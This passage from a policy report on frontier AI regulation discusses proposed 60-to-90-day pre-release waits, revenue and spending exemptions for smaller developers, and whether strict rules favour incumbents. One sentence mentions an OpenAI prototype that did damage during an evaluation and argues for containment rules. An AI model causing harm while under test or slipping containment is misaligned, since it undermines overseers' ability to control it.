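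The longer wait would give outside testers far more time than they usually get before a launch. It would also slow research considerably, since 60 to 90 days is more than half the typical gap between major releases. Testing during the wait could still cause harm. OpenAI's prototype did its damage during an evaluation, so the waiting period would also need strict containment rules.

### Whether strict rules favour the largest companies

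Critics argue that such proposals protect the leading companies. A firm with thousands of employees can hire lawyers, run safety tests and wait for approval, while a start-up may run out of money before it gets approval. When Amodei published his plan, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. Both state laws reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act based its higher tiers on how much a developer had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, argued that this lets "smaller innovators" avoid unnecessary red tape.

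Exemptions answer much, but not all, of the objection. A challenger that wants to compete at the frontier must eventually spend enough to lose its exemption, and it would then face the full cost of compliance with less revenue than its rivals. Licensing could protect incumbents the most, because their existing products could stay on sale while a newcomer waits for its first approval. A deadline for the regulator's decision would reduce that advantage.

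A wait like Amodei's could have the opposite effect. It would apply first to the company with the strongest new model, and competitors could catch up while that company waited. They would also have to wait when they reached the same level, but they would keep the progress they had made.

Large companies can also gain from weak rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress before Amodei's November essay. He thought the bill put the company's business interests ahead of safety and would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company's support for a regulation is therefore poor evidence for or against it, and it is more useful to check who would have to comply, what they would have to do before using a model internally, and whether anyone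 outside the company could stop them.
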